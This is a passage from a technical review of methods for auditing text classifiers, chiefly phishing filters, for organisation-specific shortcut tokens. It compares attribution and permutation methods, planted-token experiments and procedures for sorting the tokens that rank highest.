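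One remedy is to average only over the documents that contain the token. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Class Explanations*, using a BERT model that identifies which of two Swedish parties a parliamentary speech came from. They added up each word's LIME scores, counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each correctly classified speech, and divided the total by the word's number of occurrences. Common words such as "en" (one) fell to the bottom of the ranking. SP-LIME, an older method that picks representative speeches, was much worse at filtering out common words. Eight of the ten words listed for its top speech were common ones such as "is" and "the".

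The result is relevant to an audit because the ranking revealed party references that the researchers had missed when they tried to delete all party names before training. The second and third words on the Social Democrats' list were "moderatledda" (Moderate-led) and "kd", the abbreviation of a third party.

This remedy is noisy because a word that occurs in only three emails can top the list by chance. To reduce the noise, Saynova and colleagues dropped words found in two or fewer documents. A higher cut-off is safer in a large corpus, and printing the document count next to each score helps readers judge how reliable it is.

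If the auditor has a record of where each email came from, they can also make a separate ranking for each source. Suppose company A supplies 2% of a corpus and its name contributes 1.0 in 60% of its emails. The name averages 0.012 over the corpus but 0.6 over A's own emails, so it will probably rank near the top of A's list.

### SHAP against coefficients on news articles

*Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, 2022) compared a SHAP ranking with the coefficients of the same model, a logistic regression trained on TF-IDF values of words and short phrases. The data came from NELA-GT-2019, a collection of news articles that gives each article the reliability label of its outlet. The model's accuracy fell by nine points on articles from outlets not in the training data, so it had partly learned to recognise outlets.

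When tokens were ranked by coefficient, "tass", the Russian news agency, came third, and the top 50 also included "ap", "natural news", "cnsnews", "breitbart", "msnbc", "cnn" and "rt". When they were ranked by average absolute SHAP value, "tass" fell to 30th and the other names dropped out of the top 50. They were replaced mostly by grammatical words such as "the", which ranked 6,557th by coefficient. The researchers conclude that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

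But the averaging could explain much of this result. In a linear model, a token's average absolute SHAP value, like its standardised coefficient, depends on both the token's weight and how common it is. In an invented example, a name with a coefficient of 8 that occurs in 1% of articles, at a TF-IDF value of 0.1, gets an average of 0.016. A grammatical word with a coefficient of 0.5, whose value differs from its mean by 0.05 on average, gets 0.025 and ranks higher. Bašić and colleagues do not report a ranking that averages only over the articles containing each token, which would have shown how much of the problem comes from the SHAP values themselves.

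They also found words that were the top contributor to "reliable" in one article and to "unreliable" in another. This can happen in a linear model because w(x − x̄) changes sign when a word's value goes from above its mean to below it, which is also why "enron" has scores of both −0.98 and +0.11. They mistakenly call such reversals impossible in a linear model and treat them as evidence against SHAP. Their practical warning still holds, because an auditor who relied on the averaged SHAP ranking would have missed nearly every outlet name.

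### Testing the scores with planted tokens

With a real dataset, nobody knows for certain which tokens a neural network relies on, so it is hard to say which method is right. Bastings and colleagues solved this by planting the answer. Their experiment dates from 2021, with a revision in 2022, and has four steps:

1. Take a real dataset and add 20% more examples, made by inserting new tokens into copies of existing texts. A rule based on the new tokens sets the label of each added example.
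2. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
3. Test both on texts that all contain the planted tokens. The first model should be right almost every time and the second about half the time, which confirms that the first relies on the planted tokens.
4. Score the tokens in those texts with each method and count how many of the top positions the planted tokens occupy.

The researchers used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single token determines the label, much as a company name might. In the "token in context" rule, a token determines the label only if a second token is present. In the "ordered pair" rule, two tokens are always present and their order determines the label. They applied each rule to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

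The table gives each method's precision, which is the share of top positions held by planted tokens. The averages over the nine combinations of rule and dataset are calculated from the published figures. The LIME rows use 3,000 altered copies. Integrated gradients uses the mask token as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT: average (range) | LSTM: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
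| Gradient L2 norm | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| LIME | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, although it still beat gradient times input in one of the nine LSTM cases (0.50 against 0.35). The researchers suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. LIME performed most consistently across the two models.

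Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the plain mean of a token's gradient values, which lets positives and negatives cancel, cut BERT's precision from 0.87 or more to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did no better on BERT than gradient times input, despite needing at least 100 times as many gradient calculations. LIME improved as the number of altered copies rose from 100 to 1,000, but improved little beyond that.

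The results come from a single training run per model, and the planted tokens were perfect predictors in the added examples. A real company name is a less reliable predictor and usually appears alongside other clues to the same source. The figures are therefore more useful for choosing which method to try first than for estimating how many real signals it will find.

### Larger and newer language models

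In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran a more realistic test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They planted real actors' names in film reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but adding the actor associated with the opposite sentiment to test reviews lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. A name that rare would hardly show up in a ranking averaged over all documents.

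They then checked whether each method gave the planted name higher scores than a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method finds the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) that push towards a label and traces that push back to the input. It needs one pass through the model, while LIME needs 3,000. They did not test the gradient norm, so it is unclear whether its success on BERT carries over.

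Other recent comparisons measure something different, and their results conflict. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients for choosing which tokens to use when steering a large language model's behaviour. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which fills gaps with fluent text instead of leaving them blank, appears to score methods by how well they match words that people marked as important. That is a poor test for an audit, because a method that correctly exposed a company name would score lower if nobody had marked it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) deletes the highest-scoring tokens and checks how far the model's score for its response drops, which at least tests the model's own behaviour.

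*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a reason for caution about SHAP scores. It scored 116 internal features of a language model, then altered each one to measure its actual effect. The size of a feature's SHAP score had a correlation of only about 0.26 with the size of its effect, and the direction of the score had almost none (−0.05). The study tested internal features, not tokens, so these figures don't transfer directly to a list of words.

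Because the evidence is mixed, it makes sense for an auditor to repeat the planted-token experiment on the model being audited. The auditor would add an invented company name to a few hundred safe training emails, retrain the model, and see which method ranks the name first. For a large model, retraining is likely to be the main expense.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its verdict, which is much easier to obtain than calculated scores. Kuikel and colleagues examined such explanations with CC-SHAP, a measure that calculates SHAP values for the email's tokens twice, once for the model's verdict and once for its explanation. It scales each set so that the absolute values add up to 1, then takes the cosine similarity between the two sets. A score of 1 means that the same tokens drove the verdict and the explanation in the same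 proportions.

They tried it on 20 phishing emails from Nazario and 20 safe ones from Enron:

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, safe | Phishing emails caught | Safe emails passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

The two Llama models were highly consistent but missed most of the phishing. Llama 7B scored 0.99 for consistency on a fake Chase Bank survey that it judged legitimate, citing in part the match between the sender's name and the bank in the subject line. A high consistency score doesn't rule out a spurious signal. If "enron" drove both the verdict and the explanation, the score would be high even if the explanation never mentioned the word.

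The study also fine-tuned these models on Enron and Nazario emails, but it reports the CC-SHAP scores for "the baseline models", apparently the versions before that training. The scores therefore don't show whether the fine-tuned models relied on Enron's name, or whether their explanations would have mentioned it.

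## When importance scores raise false alarms or miss the signal

An importance ranking can mislead an auditor by placing a token the model doesn't rely on near the top, or one it does rely on low down. Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens they had planted and that the model relied on them, but the auditor of a real filter has neither piece of information.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

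In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case on hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each task they added an artificial signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

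They then checked that each model had learned the signal, using what they call a spurious score:

score = P(model predicts the marked class after the signal is added | it predicted another class before)

A model was counted as relying on a signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. An auditor can run the same check on a company name by adding it to phishing emails that the filter catches and counting how many then pass as safe.

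The researchers tested four attribution methods, each of which maps the important pixels in an image: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation (which drops negative values as the gradient passes back through the network). They compared the maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high.

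They made three comparisons:

- The known-signal measure compares a relying model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the method finds the tag.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that relying and normal models produce for images without the tag. It stands for an auditor who has never heard of the tag and looks only at ordinary images. A high value means that the relying model looks normal.
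- The false-alarm measure compares the maps that the two models produce for tagged images. A high value means that the normal model seems to rely on the tag too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

The table gives the results for the tag, in the order hands / knees / dogs.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
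| Known signal | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

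The methods found the tag in tagged images, but they also highlighted it for models that ignored it. The map for the model that relied on the tag was closer to the ideal than the normal model's in 11 of the 12 cases, but sometimes by as little as 0.01. In the remaining case, the plain gradient on dogs, the normal model came closer (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor seeing a highlighted tag on a dog photograph would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

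The blurred background was harder to find. Its known-signal values ran from 0.13 to 0.35, so the methods mostly failed even when the researchers knew what to look for. This result is less certain than the tag result, because the appendix also has a second set of blur scores for the hand X-rays, ranging from 0.49 to 0.92. Their label is undefined but appears to mean the same comparison.

The researchers also tested two methods that don't score pixels. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the auditor affects a class. It exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the concepts, but it didn't expose the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, they found no significant difference between models that relied on a signal and normal models. TCAV raised no false alarms. The other method ranks training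 images by their influence on a prediction. For all three signals, a test image with the signal brought up more training images with the signal when the model relied on it than when it didn't. However, the auditor needed a test image with the signal to start from.

### Do the scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the auditor doesn't know the signal. For attribution maps of the tag, they base this on the cause-for-concern measure. But three of the four methods score between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity, or barely more, on their own scale. On this measure, weak similarity means that the maps of a model that relies on the tag differ from a normal model's even when the image has no tag, which should alert an auditor. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion.

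The low values don't prove the opposite either, because two normal models that start from different random weights might produce maps that differ just as much. The published tables don't include this comparison. An auditor also usually has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with.

The researchers' study of 200 people is more direct evidence. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

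| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Relying model, not told | Relying model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly point out that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the relying model, and that only TCAV led informed ones to do so. But uninformed participants who saw only predictions gave the relying model a 4, while those who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3, the middle of the scale. The researchers mark all three of these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, uninformed participants also rated the relying model a point below the normal one. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful of the relying model, as they should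 have been, but not enough to stop its deployment.

All of this is image data. Auditing a text classifier is easier because a global ranking covers every email in the corpus, including those that contain the company's name, so the auditor doesn't have to pick the right example first. The name also appears in the list as a readable word. House style is more like the blurred background, because no single token reveals it, so the study's warning applies more strongly to house style than to names.

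### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are too hard to interpret. They computed the same measures on fake heatmaps made of pure noise, which scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure and 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023, so the scale evidently depends heavily on how the maps are prepared.

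Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a classifier. For each artificial signal, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

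They used two sets of computer-generated shapes and three signals: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | Score on dSprites (flat shapes) | Score on 3dshapes (solid shapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The classifier often succeeded even on images unrelated to the signal. With integrated gradients, it still scored at least 0.98 on 3dshapes images that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that would help a person identify which models relied on a signal.

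The result shows that explanations can contain information about whether a model relies on a signal, but it does little to help an auditor extract it. The classifier learned from 140 models, each trained with or without the same signal, and the researchers already knew which were which. Someone auditing one phishing filter for an unknown company name has no such collection. The models that relied on the signal had also been trained on altered images, so the classifier might have detected side effects of that training as well as the reliance itself. The two papers are compatible if people can't read most of the information in the explanations.

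### Importance and salience

The false alarms in the tag experiment raise the question of what makes a score high. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) compared two possible causes, the information a feature carries about the label and how much it stands out in the image. They trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures carried a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each carried one. In the last condition, no training picture had a watermark.

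The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The balanced networks stayed at about 0.89 on every test set.

The researchers then ran five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based form of SHAP, on test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. In all three training conditions, the ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. Across these conditions, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Between confounded and balanced networks, the training condition explained only 2% to 3%. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained without any watermarked pictures.

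Next, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that bright areas had low numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But gradient-based SHAP and one other method gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Those scores depended partly on the size of the input numbers.

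A high score for an uninformative watermark can accurately describe the model. When half the test pictures had a watermark, the AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87, so the watermark disturbed their predictions. But the AUC of the balanced networks hardly changed, and the watermark scored about 2 in those as well.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply gradients by a token's embedding values, so a token with unusually large values could score highly for that reason alone. This problem mainly affects neural networks, because in a linear model a token with zero weight always scores zero. An auditor can check for it by training a control model on a corpus in which the company's name is equally common in both classes, for example by inserting the name into phishing emails. If the name scores as highly in the control as in the original model,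 the score is poor evidence that the original model relies on the name.

### Correlated tokens share the credit

Even a logistic regression can hide a company's name, for a reason that simple arithmetic makes clear. Suppose the name, a phrase from the signature line and the office address always appear together and have the same value in every email. The model's score then depends only on the sum of their weights,

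W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k,

where k is the number of such features. The L2 penalty on them is

½(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²).

For a fixed W, the penalty is smallest when every weight equals W/k. Moving an amount a from one of these equal weights to another leaves the sum unchanged but adds a² to the penalty. The penalty is W²/(2k) with equal weights, compared with W²/2 if one feature has all the weight. Because the penalty is lower, training produces a slightly larger W, so each feature gets a little more than 1/k of the weight that a single feature would have had.

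If the name alone would have had a coefficient of −6, the three features get about −2 each. In Chakravorty and colleagues' table, −6 would rank first among the eight safe tokens, and −2 would rank below all of them. Real tokens overlap only partly, so the split is less even, but "enron", "vince" and "houston" probably share weight this way, in which case the −5.42 for "enron" understates how much the filter depends on signs that an email came from Enron. Shapley values have the same problem because they divide credit equally among interchangeable tokens.

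Permutation importance can shrink even more. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the expected score of feature j in a linear model fitted by least squares, when the score is the increase in squared error:

importance = 2βⱼ² × Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

The coefficient is squared, so a feature with 1/k of the weight gets 1/k² of the importance. Each of the three features above would score one ninth of what the name would score alone. Shuffling all three together gives the full score, because their weights are added before being squared.

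The individual scores can be zero when performance is measured by accuracy. Suppose a filter has a constant of +3 and the three features each contribute −2 when present. Every safe email contains all three and scores 3 − 6 = −3, and every phishing email contains none and scores +3. The filter classifies every email correctly using only these signs of company A. Shuffling one feature removes it from some safe emails, which then score −1 and still pass, and adds it to some phishing emails, which then score +1 and are still caught. Accuracy stays at 100%, so each feature's importance is zero. Shuffling the three as a block lowers accuracy to about 50%.

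An auditor can guard against this by finding tokens that tend to occur in the same emails and scoring them as a group. Hooker and Mentch note that no single-feature score they discuss measures the importance of a pair. The most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle features together and retrain the classifier.

### Shuffling creates emails that nobody would write

In random forests and neural networks, correlation can instead make permutation scores too high. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features with effects they had chosen. Five had the same effect, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. The linear model's ranking was still correct.

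The cause is extrapolation, or predicting for inputs unlike any in the training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the model has no basis for predictions about pregnant men. In the same way, shuffling "enron" puts the word into Nigerian fraud letters and removes it from memos that still mention Vince and Houston. Part of the measured loss then comes from strange emails that the model will never receive.

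The error can make an irrelevant feature look important. In another simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁. The forest's predictions were accurate where it had data, but in the empty regions they also varied with x₂. Since shuffling moves many test points into those regions, x₂ appeared to matter.

Hooker and Mentch recommend two fixes. One draws a feature's new values from those that are plausible given the other features. The other retrains the model after removing or shuffling the feature. Both avoid the strange inputs, but they also lower the scores of correlated features, because the remaining features can make up for the lost information. To avoid this dilution, the auditor has to score correlated features as a group.

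More recently, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) proposed three alternatives in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, and they report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Two use a Gaussian transformation, which seems better suited to continuous measurements than to word counts that are nearly all zero, so they may be hard to apply to email.

### Suppressor tokens

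A token can also have a large weight without being associated with either class if the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. According to Clark and colleagues, Haufe and others showed in 2014 that the best possible model must sometimes use suppressors.

Suppose half of company A's incoming emails are phishing. The company's mail server adds the line "Company A: do not click unknown links" to half of the phishing emails and half of the safe ones. Phishing emails also contain the word "click" once in their own text, and safe emails don't.

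| Email | Count of "click" | Count of the company's name | "Click" minus name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no warning line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, with warning line | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Phishing, no warning line | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Phishing, with warning line | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the count of the company's name from the count of "click" separates the classes perfectly, so the two tokens get weights of equal size and opposite sign. The name occurs in half of the safe emails and half of the phishing emails, so by itself it doesn't help predict the class. But an auditor who saw it near the top of the safe list would assume that the filter treats it as proof of safety. Deleting the name would lower accuracy from 100% to 75%, because an email that contains "click" once could then be either kind.

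The weight can still cause errors at other companies. If company B's server adds its own warning, which contains "click" but not company A's name, the filter will classify every safe email with that warning as phishing. Clark and colleagues point out that a change in any variable a model uses, including a suppressor, can hurt its performance.

The simplest way to spot a suppressor is to compare a token's weight with how often it occurs in each class. A large weight on a token that is equally common in both suggests suppression. Neuroscientists who apply linear classifiers to brain recordings face the same difficulty, and Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, name correlated predictors as one reason why the weights are hard to interpret. Haufe and his co-authors proposed a correction, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined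 speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* sets out in general form. For a classifier with a single score s, it reduces to

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s) / Var(s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, a is 1 for "click" and 0 for the company's name.

The same formula helps with duplicated tokens. If three features always appear together, each has the same covariance with the score as a single feature would, so none looks unimportant. But a token the model doesn't use can also get a high value if it often appears with tokens the model does use. The corrected list is therefore better for finding out what kind of email the model associates with each class, while the raw weights are better for seeing which tokens it uses.

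### What the impossibility results cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can be no better than guessing for answering certain questions. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if an example's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that example and its average output on a comparison set. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

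Suppose an auditor uses such an attribution to decide whether a model's output near some example responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the share of responsive models that the auditor recognises, and specificity is the share of unresponsive ones. If the possible models include all those that an ordinary neural network can represent, then in the worst case

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity.

A coin toss does equally well.

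Two small models show why, each with a feature value of 1 and a comparison value of 0. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range. The second model's output, as in the earlier example for integrated gradients, reaches 1 halfway and then stays flat. Integrated gradients gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models because the total rise is the same, so the auditor can't tell from the attribution that only the first model responds to a small decrease from 1. A plain gradient shows this difference but misses the second model's overall dependence on the feature. The right method depends on whether the auditor wants to measure the effect of a small change or of the whole move from the comparison value.

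The theorem doesn't apply if the auditor knows that the model is linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods they tested then recover its behaviour exactly. The formal proof assumes features that can change by small amounts. They say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a token that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that these methods fail on the models people actually train.

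The researchers tested that last point on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on images. The researchers tested no text classifiers, so their findings give an email auditor reason to be careful with SHAP but aren't direct evidence that it fails on email. Dishonest developers are another risk, since several studies cited by Adebayo and colleagues show that people can build models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

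Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it. In their example, testing whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark takes about 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. Checking a company name takes much less computation. Occlusion needs two predictions for each email that contains the name, and the auditor counts the verdicts that change. Deleting suspected duplicates at the same time prevents them from masking the effect.

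## Deciding which high-scoring tokens are organisation-specific

An importance ranking can put "enron", a company's name, next to "meeting", an ordinary office word, and "click", plausible evidence of phishing. To tell them apart, the auditor needs information from outside the ranking, mainly the source of each email. Most of the work is counting, but some tokens also require a judgement about where the filter will run.

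### A sorting procedure

The auditor takes the top 100 or so tokens at each end of the ranking and does four things with each one:

1. Count the emails that contain it, separately for each source and each class.
2. Check whether it still predicts the class among emails from a single source.
3. Look it up in lists of the organisation's names, including its staff, offices, products and projects.
4. Read a random sample of the emails that contain it, from both classes if possible.

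The second step is usually the most informative. Within one source the organisation is constant, so a token that only identifies the organisation can't predict the class there.

Suppose a corpus has 4,000 safe emails from Enron, 3,000 phishing emails from an archive, and 1,000 safe and 1,000 phishing emails from a university mail server. The table gives invented counts of the emails that contain each token. The odds ratio is the odds that an email contains the token in the class where the token is more common, divided by the same odds in the other class. A ratio of 1 means the token doesn't predict the class.

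| Token | Enron, safe (4,000) | Archive, phishing (3,000) | University, safe (1,000) | University, phishing (1,000) | Odds ratio, whole corpus | Odds ratio, university only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enron | 2,400 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 461 | 1.0 |
| meeting | 1,000 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 10.7 | 2.1 |
| click | 200 | 1,500 | 100 | 400 | 14.2 | 6.0 |

"Enron" strongly predicts safe mail in the whole corpus, with an odds ratio of 461, but doesn't predict it within the university's mail. Only four university emails contain the word, so the 95% confidence interval for the university odds ratio is wide, from about 0.1 to 7. Even 7 is far below 461, so nearly all of the association comes from the source of the mail. "Click" keeps an odds ratio of 6 within the university's mail, where it can't be a sign of Enron or of the archive. It is therefore evidence of phishing, though its odds ratio in the whole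 corpus overstates its strength.

"Meeting" is hard to judge because it is partly organisation-specific and partly a general sign of safe mail. The university ratio of 2.1 has a confidence interval of about 1.4 to 3.1, so the word favours safe mail there too. But 2.1 is less than a third of the way from 1 to 10.7 on the logarithmic scale that logistic regression uses, so most of the association comes from Enron's staff using the word more than the university's do (25% of safe emails against 8%). "Meeting" is a valid sign of safe mail, but a filter trained on this corpus would probably give it too much weight.

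Attackers can also use words that a filter associates with safe mail. *That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) gives an example of spearphishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person or company. The email refers to a recent meeting, asks for a report and mentions an attached template. "Meeting" and "attach" are among the strongest signs of safe mail in Chakravorty and colleagues' filter, so both would make this email look safer.

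If several sources contain both classes, the auditor can pool them with the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

The sums run over the sources. For each source, a and b are the numbers of safe and phishing emails that contain the token, c and d are the corresponding numbers that don't, and n is the total. A source with only one class adds zero to both sums, so Enron and the archive don't affect the result. If no source has both classes, as in Kuikel and colleagues' training set, the auditor can't run this check but can still compare Enron's safe mail with another company's. That comparison shows whether a token indicates the source, but not whether it helps to detect phishing.

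A token can affect a classifier's predictions even if it appears in more than one class. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in reviews. Each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and a fifth of those were from the class it wasn't meant to indicate. Accuracy still fell by 4 percentage points on test reviews where the name indicated the wrong class. A cut-off that flags only tokens found in a single class would miss such names.

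Name lists are quick to apply, but they miss some organisation-specific tokens and wrongly flag others. Software that recognises names relies partly on capital letters, so it works better on the original emails than on the lower-case tokens in the ranking. Some names, such as "Chase" and "Apple", are also ordinary words, and only reading the emails will show which meaning is common. Reading also catches signals that no list contains. In Chakravorty and colleagues' data, reading a few emails containing each token would probably have shown whether "language" came from a linguists' mailing list and whether "http" was left over from badly cleaned links.

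### Matching words in similar contexts

Researchers have tried to automate this judgement, mostly on reviews and online comments. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) call a word genuine if, all else being equal, a person would expect it to help determine the label. "Spielberg" often appears in positive film reviews, but replacing it with another director's name shouldn't change a review's sentiment.

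Their method looks for natural versions of that replacement. For each sentence s that contains a word w, it takes the five words on either side of w and uses BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence s* without w. The estimated effect of the word is

τ(w) = (1/N) Σ [y(s) − y(s*)],

where y is +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, and N is the number of sentences containing w. In one match, "refreshing" in a positive sentence lines up with "rare" in a negative one, which contributes 2. In another, "spielberg" lines up with "kevin" and both sentences are positive, which contributes 0.

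Good matches don't always exist, so the researchers combined τ with other features, such as the similarity of the matches and the word's original coefficient. They used words that people had labelled to train a second classifier on these features, which predicts whether a word is spurious or genuine. The table shows its AUC, with spurious words as the positive class.

| Dataset | Labelled words (spurious / genuine) | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the related dataset |
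|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 / 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 / 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 / 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 / 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are useful for deciding which words to check first but too low for automatic deletion. The last column is encouraging because it suggests that an auditor could reuse labels from a similar task, although the toxic comments lost almost 10 points that way. (The paper's text instead reports a loss of 6% for the tweets, which its table shows as a gain.)

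Matching works poorly on a corpus like Kuikel and colleagues', where the source determines the label. The closest match for an Enron sentence about a meeting will probably be another Enron sentence, which is also safe, so "meeting" gets an effect of zero. "Password" gets zero in the phishing archive for the same reason, and both words look spurious. Requiring matches from the other source doesn't help, because the labels then always differ and every word looks genuine. Like the counting procedure, matching needs at least one source that contains both classes.

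### Comparing datasets and swapping synonyms

A company's name should matter much less in another company's data. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) use this idea to find candidate tokens without labelling words by hand. They score tokens by BERT's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the summary that the classifier reads. To keep rare tokens from ranking highly by chance, they subtract λ/log(1 + c) from each token's score, where c is the number of times the token occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty.

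They then apply the same model to two datasets, rescale each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, and rank tokens by the difference:

difference(t) = I_A(t) − I_B(t)

A token near the top of the ranking matters in dataset A but not in dataset B. "Good" and "terrible" should rank low because they matter in both. But "delicious" will rank high if A contains restaurant reviews and B contains film reviews, even though it is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive.

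In a final step, the researchers try to remove such false alarms by replacing each suspected token with synonyms. If the model's accuracy hardly changes, they treat the token as genuine and drop it from the list, but they keep it if accuracy changes a lot. In one product review, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" turned a positive prediction negative.

Paid annotators reviewed the results and judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 tokens that the annotators confirmed as shortcuts.

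| Reviews | Attention scores only | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
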